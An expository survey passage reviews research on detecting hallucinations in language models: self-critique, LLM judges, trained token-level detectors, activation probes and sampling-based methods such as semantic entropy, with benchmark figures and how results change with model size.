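In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI both to write summaries and to point out flaws in them, a task where the model can check claims against a source text. In one example, a model wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to find. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that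 scale improved the critiques more than the summaries.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to judge that an answer is flawed with its ability to explain the flaw. Explanation lagged behind, and they found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. So a detector that relies on a model to name the error may miss some flawed answers that the same model would flag if asked only for a yes or no.

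Song and colleagues found a more regular trend in mathematics. They divided the gap by the room left for improvement. For example, a model that goes from 50% to 55% correct after filtering has a relative gap of 10%, while one that goes from 90% to 93% has a relative gap of 30%. With some checking methods, such as having the model reason and then give a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it grows with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute would add about the same number of percentage points within a model family.

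The absolute gap did not grow with model size. In one comparison, when Qwen-2 models were asked for the probability that an answer was correct, the gap was 3.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Larger models made fewer errors and filtering removed a larger share of them, but it did not improve accuracy by more points.

Song and colleagues also report that small models, including that 0.5-billion-parameter model and Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap with nearly every checking method. The 3.4 points are an exception, so the result depends partly on how the researcher asks for the verdict. Some medium-sized models also showed no gap when asked for a probability, but showed one when asked to reason first.

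Sudoku gives the clearest evidence that a model may need to be large to benefit from an easy check. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 puzzles on four-by-four grids. Checking a grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing from filtering their answers with their own checks. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles before filtering and 26% after. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but very little checked sudoku, which could explain why a check that is easy in theory didn't help them.

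### When models produce better than they judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found evidence of the opposite pattern. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. Models and people each produced responses, which human raters marked as correct or incorrect. They also had to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at producing correct responses but worse at picking them out. Both models did so on seven datasets.

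The models could fit the paradox and still be better at judging than at producing. For example, a model might score 80% at producing and 85% at judging, while people score 75% and 95%. The model has a positive generation-verification gap, but it fits the paradox because people who produce equally good answers would judge them better.

Generation is easier in open-ended tasks. A conversation can continue in thousands of acceptable ways, and a model needs to find only one of them, whereas a question about a birthday has a single right answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator similarly succeeds by keeping to a safe part of the true language.

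The same experiments show how much a checking score can depend on how plausible the false answers are. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously unrelated, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate in both cases. Models also often made mistakes when questioned about text they had just written. In one story by GPT-4, three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that they had sketched only one design. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these differences may have changed in newer models. The effect of subtle errors is still relevant because a model's own hallucinations are usually plausible.

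### Catching an error and correcting it

To correct itself, a model has to detect its errors, find better answers, and leave its correct answers alone. Attempts to make models do this have often disappointed. Researchers sometimes cite these results as evidence that models can't check their own work, but a model can fail to correct itself even when it detects its errors.

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, then checks them and flags 12 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. It then answers the 28 flagged questions again. If it corrects 4 of the wrong answers but gets 6 of the previously right ones wrong, its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The check is still useful, because 43% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 20% of all answers. A user who looked up the flagged answers elsewhere would catch 12 of the 20 errors.

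Model size also affects correction. Saunders and colleagues found that large models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones showed no improvement. Song and colleagues trained each Qwen-1.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers it had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size.

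After several rounds of training, a model was more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce a correct answer at least once in many attempts. This suggests that, for some questions, the models were discarding correct answers they rarely produced and settling on wrong ones. Once training has removed the errors that a model's check can detect, that check is of little use against the remaining errors.

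## Language models as judges of text, from small to frontier models

A developer can also have a different language model check the answers. This detector needs only the text, so it works with any generator, and the developer can swap it for a larger or newer model. In a 2024 test, stronger detectors missed more errors than weaker ones, but in tests from 2025 and 2026, larger and newer detectors mostly caught more errors. In mathematics, training on labelled examples improved small detectors more than extra size did.

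### Stronger models that flagged less

Kamoi and colleagues built their benchmark, ReaLMistake, from three tasks on which GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B often fail. In the first, the model writes a mathematical word problem that meets a list of requirements, then solves it. In the second, it checks each detail of a claim against a passage of evidence. In the third, it answers a factual question, or classifies the question as unanswerable if it contains a factual mistake. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the 900 responses, with a second person verifying each label. On a sample of the responses, human experts averaged an F1 score of 95.7 at finding the errors.

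Many of these errors are not hallucinations. In the first task, for example, 57% of GPT-4's responses failed to follow an instruction. Errors in the third task are closest to the hallucinations discussed here, because that task depends on what the model knows. In that task, 41% of GPT-4's responses contained a factual error.

The 12 detectors ranged from Gemma 7B to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Kamoi and colleagues compared each detector's results with its public rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On GPT-4's responses, detectors with higher ratings had higher precision but lower error recall. The table shows three of the detectors. Its last two columns are estimates from the published precision and recall, which are averages over four prompts.

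| Task | Detector | Precision | Error recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | Llama 2 70B | 73% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 95% | 36% | 3% | 66% |
| | GPT-4 (January 2024) | 89% | 60% | 12% | 74% |
| Checking a claim | Llama 2 70B | 62% | 83% | 85% | 49% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| | GPT-4 (January 2024) | 95% | 12% | 1% | 55% |
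| Answering or rejecting a question | Llama 2 70B | 65% | 79% | 69% | 55% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 26% | 14% | 56% |
| | GPT-4 (January 2024) | 88% | 13% | 3% | 55% |

Error recall depends both on how well a detector separates wrong responses from right ones and on how readily it flags responses. In the third task, Llama 2 flagged about 76% of the responses, Claude 3 Opus 22% and GPT-4 9%. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, a little above chance, so they differed mainly in how readily they flagged. In the first task, GPT-4 was clearly better than Llama 2 at separating right from wrong, but it had lower error recall because Llama 2 flagged so many responses, including nearly half of the correct ones.

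The lower error recall of stronger models therefore doesn't mean that they were worse at recognising errors. But it is a problem for users, who can't lower the threshold of a detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Kamoi and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt's wording had very little effect on the error recall of strong models, although they had a large effect on average across all 12 models.

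In the third task, GPT-4 caught 62% of the errors in Llama 2's responses but only 13% of those in responses by an earlier version of GPT-4. It may have accepted more of the earlier version's errors because they resembled what it would have written itself.

Kamoi and colleagues also tried three common ways to improve a judge: taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same model, combining the verdicts of several models, and giving the detector written steps to follow. None of these improved detection. They also read a sample of explanations from five detectors and found that the open models often gave wrong reasons even when the verdict was right. A user who checks a flag by reading its explanation could therefore reject a correct flag.

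On GPT-4's responses, the best of the 12 models scored an F1 of 70.9, while a detector that flagged every response would have scored about 77.

### Errors from real conversations

Kamoi and colleagues chose their tasks to make models fail. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, instead used conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 400 of these conversations, each with two questions and two answers. It leaves out topics such as story writing and coding, where errors are hard to label objectively. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31%. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and numbers, and also for questions about dates and times.

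Six open models then judged the answers one at a time, using a prompt that defined hallucination. The table gives their results, with the false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Error recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 8% | 60% | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 19% | 65% | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 19% | 65% | 52 |
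| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 28% | 72% | 62 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65% | 17% | 74% | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 16% | 65% | 51 |

The best detector, Qwen 3 32B, flagged 256 answers, of which 162 contained hallucinations, and missed another 89 that did. Larger models generally did better, but Llama 3.3 70B was no better than Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a ninth of its size. The 70B model raised slightly fewer false alarms but also caught slightly fewer errors. The two best detectors were also the only ones from model families released in 2025. The test can't separate the effect of size from that of newness, because it covered only six models and they also differ in how they were trained.

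Part of the gap between these scores and 100 comes from inconsistent labels. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, with only moderate agreement, and a single annotator labelled the other 200. When Ren and colleagues scored the three annotators against each other, the average F1 was 74, so Qwen 3's 64 was 10 points below the human average.

The labels also cover more than false statements. In one case, someone asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. The annotators called this a hallucination because it didn't answer the question, even though a description like that can be entirely true. Answers that conflicted with the user's request account for 85 of the 251 hallucinations. Detectors that check only for false claims would miss many of these, although their instructions were to count them.

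As in ReaLMistake, combining detectors didn't help. Ren and colleagues tried majority voting with three groups of models, and none had a higher F1 than Qwen 3 alone, probably because the models often made the same mistakes. Giving the detector the first question and answer as context for judging the second lowered F1 for every model except Qwen 3, which gained less than half a point.

### Planted errors and frontier models

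AuthenHallu includes no frontier model as a detector. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested two that were at the frontier in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and four cheaper models. The models reviewed research papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics, after a language model had planted errors in them. All six reviewed the same 24 papers.

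A detector was credited with finding an error only if one of its comments quoted the altered passage and another language model judged that the comment described the planted error. Each detector received a single prompt to review the whole paper. Each also ran inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab that shows a model one passage at a time, with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper.

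With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. Three of the cheaper models, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each found about 31%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 14.7%. OpenAIReview raised every score, to 71.6% for GPT-5.5 and 68.1% for Claude, and to between 33.0% and 55.8% for the cheaper models. So GPT-5.5 with one prompt found slightly more errors than the best cheaper model with OpenAIReview.

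How often GPT-5.5 found an error depended on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Example | One prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | Reversed cause and effect | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | A false statement of a result | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | A circular argument | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to the mathematics | A flipped sign | 45.8% | 47.3% |

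The figures for faulty reasoning are less certain than the others, and the paper's introduction gives different ones, a rise from 36.8% to 68.4%. Small changes to the mathematics were the hardest to find, and reading passage by passage hardly helped. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%. Most of the doubtful cases were changed numbers or altered empirical claims.

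In this test, unlike ReaLMistake, stronger models had higher error recall. One reason could be that the prompts asked for a list of problems instead of a single verdict and the scoring didn't penalize wrong comments, so a model that commented on everything would do well. But the number of comments doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between models. In a separate test of OpenAIReview on machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote about 13 comments per paper. If they also wrote similar numbers of comments on the papers with planted errors, Claude found twice as many errors with about as many comments.

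The six models also found different errors. Together they found 83.3% of all errors, counting any that at least one model found. A majority vote would keep only the errors that most models flagged. Pooling also combines the false alarms of all six models, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Nguyen and colleagues got some evidence about false alarms from a public website running OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.6. Users rated 407 comments positively and 283 negatively. According to a language model that classified the negative votes, 109 of those 283 comments described a problem that didn't exist. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these numbers can't give a reliable false-alarm rate.

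Planted errors are probably easier to find than a model's own hallucinations. Changing a sign or a claim in a finished paper leaves the rest unchanged, so other passages may contradict the change. A model that hallucinates while writing can keep the rest of its text consistent with the false statement. A language model also wrote the planted errors, and a second one filtered out those that looked like typing mistakes or had no consequences. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could favour errors that language models notice easily, in which case the scores would overstate how well models find the errors experts care about.

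The same problem affects the altered share prices and basketball scores that Davidson and colleagues used to test GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Larger models also rejected more of the false candidates in those tests. GPT-5.5's 59.8% can't be compared with the 13% of errors that GPT-4 caught in ReaLMistake's third task to measure how much detectors have improved, because the errors, instructions and scoring were all different. Nguyen and colleagues also ran every model without its reasoning mode, which could have made the newer models look weaker than they are.

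*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) likewise found that stronger models were better at detecting errors in legal citations. They caught over 80% of misquotations and misrepresented cases, while weaker models caught about 50%. However, the models in this test could use tools to look things up.

### Training a small detector with labels

Developers can also improve a detector by training it on labelled errors. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, using four Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their detector, TokenHD, reads a solution to a maths problem and scores how likely each token is to be part of an error. It doesn't write any reasoning, so it is fast and takes little compute.

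The training set had about 49,000 solutions, most of them containing errors. The labels came from four larger or more capable "critic" models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Each critic marked parts of the solutions as wrong. Min and colleagues then combined the marks, giving more weight to critics whose marks better matched reference labels on a small separate sample. GPT-5 and o3, which are more expensive to run, provided the reference labels for the tests.

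The table shows results on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. F1 measures how well the flagged tokens match the reference labels in solutions that contain errors. The last column gives the share of tokens that the trained detector wrongly flags in correct solutions.

| Parameters | F1 before training | F1 after training | Wrongly flagged tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.9 | 63.6 | 5.2% |
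| 1.7 billion | 24.0 | 64.4 | 1.9% |
| 4 billion | 42.2 | 64.6 | 1.9% |
| 8 billion | 49.5 | 64.6 | 1.3% |

Before training, the largest model scored five times as high as the smallest. After training, all four were within one point of each other, and even the smallest beat QwQ-32B, which scored 55.1. QwQ-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters and had helped label the training data. The larger trained detectors still had an advantage because they raised fewer false alarms, but training made false alarms more common at every size. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, wrongly flagged only 0.2% of tokens before training.

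The critic o4-mini still led on all four of the paper's mathematical benchmarks. It scored 71.4 on Math-500 and 76.1 on problems from a 2025 American competition, while the TokenHD models scored at most 64.6 and 68.9, respectively. It also flagged almost nothing in correct solutions. Its lead may partly reflect the reference labels, because OpenAI made both o4-mini and the two models that supplied them, and all three may mark errors in similar ways.

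TokenHD's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the critics'. But AUROC measures ranking, which puts the critics at a disadvantage because they only marked text as wrong or not wrong. TokenHD's graded scores do let users set their own threshold, which they couldn't do with the cautious judges in ReaLMistake.

TokenHD beat an older kind of trained detector, a 72-billion-parameter model, by 30 to 57 points, but this comparison is less informative. The larger model grades whole steps of a solution, so the researchers had to give every token in a step the same score. That puts the larger model at a disadvantage when the error is a single number.

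When Min and colleagues trained detectors on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the data, scores rose until about half of the data was used and then improved much more slowly. Label errors might be one cause, because the combined labels scored only about 78 against the reference labels. They can't be the only cause, since the detectors stayed well below 78.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. A detector trained only on mathematics scored 49 and 41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding programming examples raised these scores to 74 and 70 and barely changed the mathematics score. Adapting the detector to a different generator was harder. All the training solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, and the detector scored only 41 on Math-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding examples from Gemini raised this score by one point.

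Size made a clearer difference to trained detectors in an earlier study. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters to judge solutions to school maths problems, then tested them on harder competition problems. The larger detectors were better at classifying solutions as right or wrong and at picking the best of several solutions, whether they only output a score or first wrote out their reasoning.

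The TokenHD results fit this pattern. Increasing the model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised F1 by less than one point on Math-500 but by 2 to 5 points on the other three benchmarks. Math-500's problems come from the same collection as part of the training data, so a larger model may help more when the errors are less like those it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues also show why it can help to have a detector reason before scoring. In one problem, two streaming services "normally cost $10 a month each", with a 20% discount for buying both. The proposed solution left out the word "each" and gave a total of $8 instead of $16. A detector trained to output only a score gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A detector that wrote out its reasoning calculated the correct price and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

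The second figure is an average over 32 checks of the solution. Averaging improved these trained detectors at every size, although asking the same model several times hadn't helped the prompted judges in ReaLMistake. On the school maths problems, even the 2-billion-parameter detector that reasoned first did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that the researchers had prompted but not trained to judge. Gemini had written the reasoning examples used to train the detectors, but it had a reference solution for each problem, so it could explain errors it might have missed alone.

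Both studies concern mathematics, where a solution usually contains everything a detector needs to find the mistake. A detector with only the text can reject a false birthday only if it has already learned the correct one. Labels can teach it when to flag an answer, but it can't learn birthdays that are missing from both the labels and its earlier training. Since larger models can usually store more facts, a very small detector might do much worse on facts than on mathematics.

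### What the "Mirage" study varied

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that metrics for hallucination "show inconsistent gains with parameter scaling". The parameters are those of the models that generated the text, so the result does not show whether larger detectors are better than small ones. The study had 37 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, answer questions about popular misconceptions and take part in conversations based on a given text, and scored all their responses with the same metrics.

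The metrics included word overlap with a correct answer, similarity of meaning to the source text, and a trained classifier called Critic. Another metric was a judge that the paper calls GPT-4, though its appendix shows that the model was GPT-4o-mini. The "inconsistent gains" are that some metrics indicated larger generators hallucinated less, while others showed no clear trend or the reverse.

Kulkarni and colleagues don't report human labels for these responses, so a flat trend could mean that the larger generators were no better or that the metric missed an improvement. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor scores for similarity to the source text but good scores from Critic and the GPT-4o-mini judge. Kulkarni and colleagues write that only the GPT-4o-mini judge found a significant effect of generator size on both datasets, but their table of significance tests shows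 that several other metrics also did at the usual 5% level.

The study tested the detectors on other datasets, where the responses already had labels. The GPT-4o-mini judge was the most reliable single detector, with an average F1 of 0.74, weighted by how common hallucinated and correct responses were, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for random guessing. Critic scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of conversations similar to its training data, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on two other sets, about the same as guessing. TokenHD also did much worse outside the area it was trained for, on programming problems.

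The "mirage" is that a useless detector can look accurate. Two of the metrics flagged every response on two of the conversation datasets. Because most responses in those datasets contained hallucinations, the metrics' verdicts were mostly right and largely matched those of the better detectors, even though they did not distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones.

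## Detectors that use internal states or repeated answers

A text judge evaluates only the finished answer. Probes also use the model's internal activations, which may differ between hallucinated and correct answers. Methods such as semantic entropy compare the model's repeated answers to the same question, which may vary when it hallucinates.

Probes of a model's internal states mostly work better on larger models when the model reads answers that someone else prepared. The gains from size are smaller and less consistent when the probes are used on the model's own answers. Both these probes and detectors that compare repeated answers have trouble with errors that the model makes confidently every time.

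### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 activations per token at each one. To build a probe, researchers ask the model questions with known answers and save the activations at one layer for one token, often the last. They then label each of the model's answers as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with the known answer.

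Researchers then fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to the saved activations and labels. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of hallucination, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The sum is 0.7, so the probability is 67%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty for large weights.

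The last step is to test the probe on answers it wasn't trained on. With 3,584 weights and only 500 answers, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers often divide the answers into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, also trained probes on random labels as a check. On held-out data, these probes had an AUROC of 0.500, which is exactly chance.

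Lee and colleagues detected false answers using a single direction in the models' activations, which they calculated by subtracting the average activations for true answers from the average for false ones. Scoring each answer only by its position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe that used all the activations reached 0.952, and a small neural network did no better. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, detection fell to chance.

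### Larger models reading the same answers

In these experiments, the probed model only read the answers, which came from existing datasets of correct and false responses. Lee and colleagues ran the same test on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so the detector grew while the text it judged stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.865 for the smallest model, Qwen2 0.5B, and 0.979 for Llama 3.1 70B.

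The table shows results for one family, the Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. HaluEval and FaithDial contain replies from conversations. Each figure is for the layer that worked best.

| Parameters | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| 3 billion | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| 7 billion | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| 14 billion | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
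| 32 billion | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |

The HaluEval score falls slightly between 14 and 32 billion parameters and between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, although Lee and colleagues describe the increase as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses. The overall increase is still clear, especially on TruthfulQA, where the share of answer pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order falls from 8.8% to 3.1%.

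Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) also enlarged only the detector in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, but found much less benefit. Their system has an open model read a source document, a question and another model's answer. They took 18 kinds of measurement, most of them from the open model's internal states, and trained a combination of classifiers on about 72,000 labelled examples. The most useful measurement was attention to the source, or how much the open model draws on the document while processing the answer. The system doesn't need the generator's activations, so it also works on answers from closed models such as GPT-4.

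Across seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. It rose from 0.825 with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.835 with the 7-billion one, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly beat the 8-billion one.

The design of the system may have kept the scores close together. All seven readers shared one of the 18 measurements, the score from a separate hallucination detector made by Vectara. Two others, the overlap in words between answer and source and the ratio of their lengths, also depend very little on the reader. The task matters too, because a reader given the source needs less knowledge of its own. On a set of medical answers, where knowledge should help more, the AUROC rose from 0.974 with the smallest Qwen to 0.990 with the 7-billion-parameter one.

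### Probing a model's own answers

In self-detection, the generator grows along with the detector. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters answer 500 trivia questions. They then trained a probe on each model's activations and compared it with a simple confidence measure, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The table shows the four Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text.

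| Parameters | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |

Confidence became more informative with each increase in model size, but the probe was best at 1.4 billion parameters. Confidence also beat the probe in two of the three models from other families, all but the smallest, GPT-2 Small. For most of these models, a developer with access to token probabilities would therefore have done better to use confidence than to probe the activations.

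Roy and colleagues' probe results seem weak at every model size. They conclude that models below 400 million parameters have no reliable signal in their activations, but the results don't support a threshold that clear. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters, and its probe scored 0.677, higher than the probes for both 7-billion-parameter models. The smallest models also provided few correct answers for training the probes, about 66 from GPT-2 Small and about 48 from Pythia-160M. Each published score is the best of five token positions, which inflates all the scores.

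One advantage of a probe over confidence is that it can run before the model writes anything. At that point, the AUROC was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because there is no answer to judge yet, the probe can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question wrong, much like the models that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict their own success. That estimate could still be enough to trigger a search for outside information.

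Roy and colleagues also tried to correct hallucinations by shifting the activations along the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and no wrong answer became right. Lee and colleagues, however, report that Qwen2.5-7B chose true answers more often when they removed their direction from its activations. Their test was multiple choice, so the true answer was already in the list. Changing how a model's activations represent uncertainty can't supply a fact the model never learned.

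Some detectors use internal states without a probe. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from image recognition that needs no labels or training. It measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by applying that token's list of weights to its final activations, and the token with the highest score is its top choice. For any alternative, the distance to a change of choice is the gap between the two scores divided by the distance between the two lists of weights. If the gap is 3 and the lists are 1.5 apart, the activations would have to move by 2 before the alternative caught up. The detector scales these distances and averages them over the alternatives and then over the whole answer. A small average suggests a hallucination.

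They tested it on models from the Qwen3 family answering multiple-choice questions about common sense. The AUROC was 0.589 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.596 with 1.7 billion, 0.639 with 4 billion and 0.669 with 8 billion. In a separate test with 32 billion parameters, it was 0.657. On these questions, self-detection improved with size up to 8 billion parameters but was no better at 32 billion. At its best, the detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one only about two-thirds of the time.

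### Good scores that don't carry over

Even a single model can score much higher on prepared answers than on its own. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.949 on prepared answers from TruthfulQA in Lee and colleagues' test, but 0.671 on its own trivia answers in Roy and colleagues' test. The tests also used different questions and numbers of examples, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the source of the answers caused the gap.

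In a more direct comparison, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer 817 TruthfulQA questions itself, and it got 370 wrong. The probe for prepared answers reached an AUROC of 0.943 on these questions. But when the researchers applied the direction that separated true from false prepared answers to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. A probe trained on the model's own answers might do better, as Roy and colleagues' probes did. But the high scores in the 25-model study, and the improvement with size, apply to text the model didn't write.

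Probes also transfer badly from one dataset to another. Lee and colleagues compared the directions from their three datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged about 0.12 between datasets, but was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different topics. They suggest that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. Probes for Mistral 7B that were adapted with 500 examples from the new dataset had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

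Another explanation is that probes learn features of the dataset that correlate with hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in RAGTruth, the dataset that Singh and colleagues used. RAGTruth covers answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, but in only about half of its answers and summaries.

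A rule that flags every text generated from structured data and no others had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, one of the best published detectors based on internal states, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version. A linear probe scored 0.795 overall, but only between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe that recognised the structured-data task from the activations every time. A probe for hallucinations could therefore get much of its overall score by recognising the task.

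The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 when it was applied to SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages of text. The more elaborate detectors did about as badly. The proxy readers' overall RAGTruth scores may depend partly on the same shortcut, since their training data covered the same three tasks.

In the proxy-reader experiment, larger models did only slightly better on new data. Singh and colleagues tested their readers on LLM-AggreFact, which they had kept out of training. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger reader's balanced accuracy was only 1 to 2 percentage points higher. All seven readers scored between 67% and 70%, below the 75% of MiniCheck-FT5, a specialised fact-checking model. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to document length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters, while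 those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000.

### Asking the same question again

When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answer may change each time it is asked. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, compares an answer with several others that the same model gives to the same prompt. One version uses a second, smaller model to estimate the probability that each of the other answers contradicts the original, then averages these probabilities. A high average marks the original as suspect. Suppose the original gives a birthday of 15 June and the model generates three more answers. If two give different dates and get a contradiction probability of 0.90 each, and the third repeats 15 June and gets 0.03, the average is 0.61.

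Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, instead measures how spread out the answers are. It first groups them by meaning, putting two answers together only if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the model answers the birthday question five times with "15 June", "June 15th", "on 15 June", "3 July" and "1 January". The first three mean the same, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.95. (This version counts answers, but it is also possible to weight them by the probabilities that the model gave them.)

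| Five sampled answers | Group shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All mean the same | 1 | 0 |
| Four agree, one differs | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Three agree, two others differ | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
| All differ | 0.2 each | 1.61 |

Without the grouping, the birthday answers would have an entropy of 1.61, because no two are worded identically. A model that knows a fact but varies its phrasing would look as uncertain as one that guesses.

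Entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a novel by Dickens might give a different correct title each time. Long chains of reasoning cause a similar problem, because there are many valid ways to reach the same result. Liu and colleagues tested semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT on one set of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematical problems, taking three samples per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.65 and SelfCheckGPT 0.64 to 0.74, while the detector based on distances scored 0.68 to 0.76 from a single answer. Taking ten samples instead of three raised SelfCheckGPT's score on one of the mathematics sets by only half a percentage point.

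Their own method has the opposite weakness. Its advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer may be only a few tokens long, which leaves less to average over.

### Labels that penalise long answers

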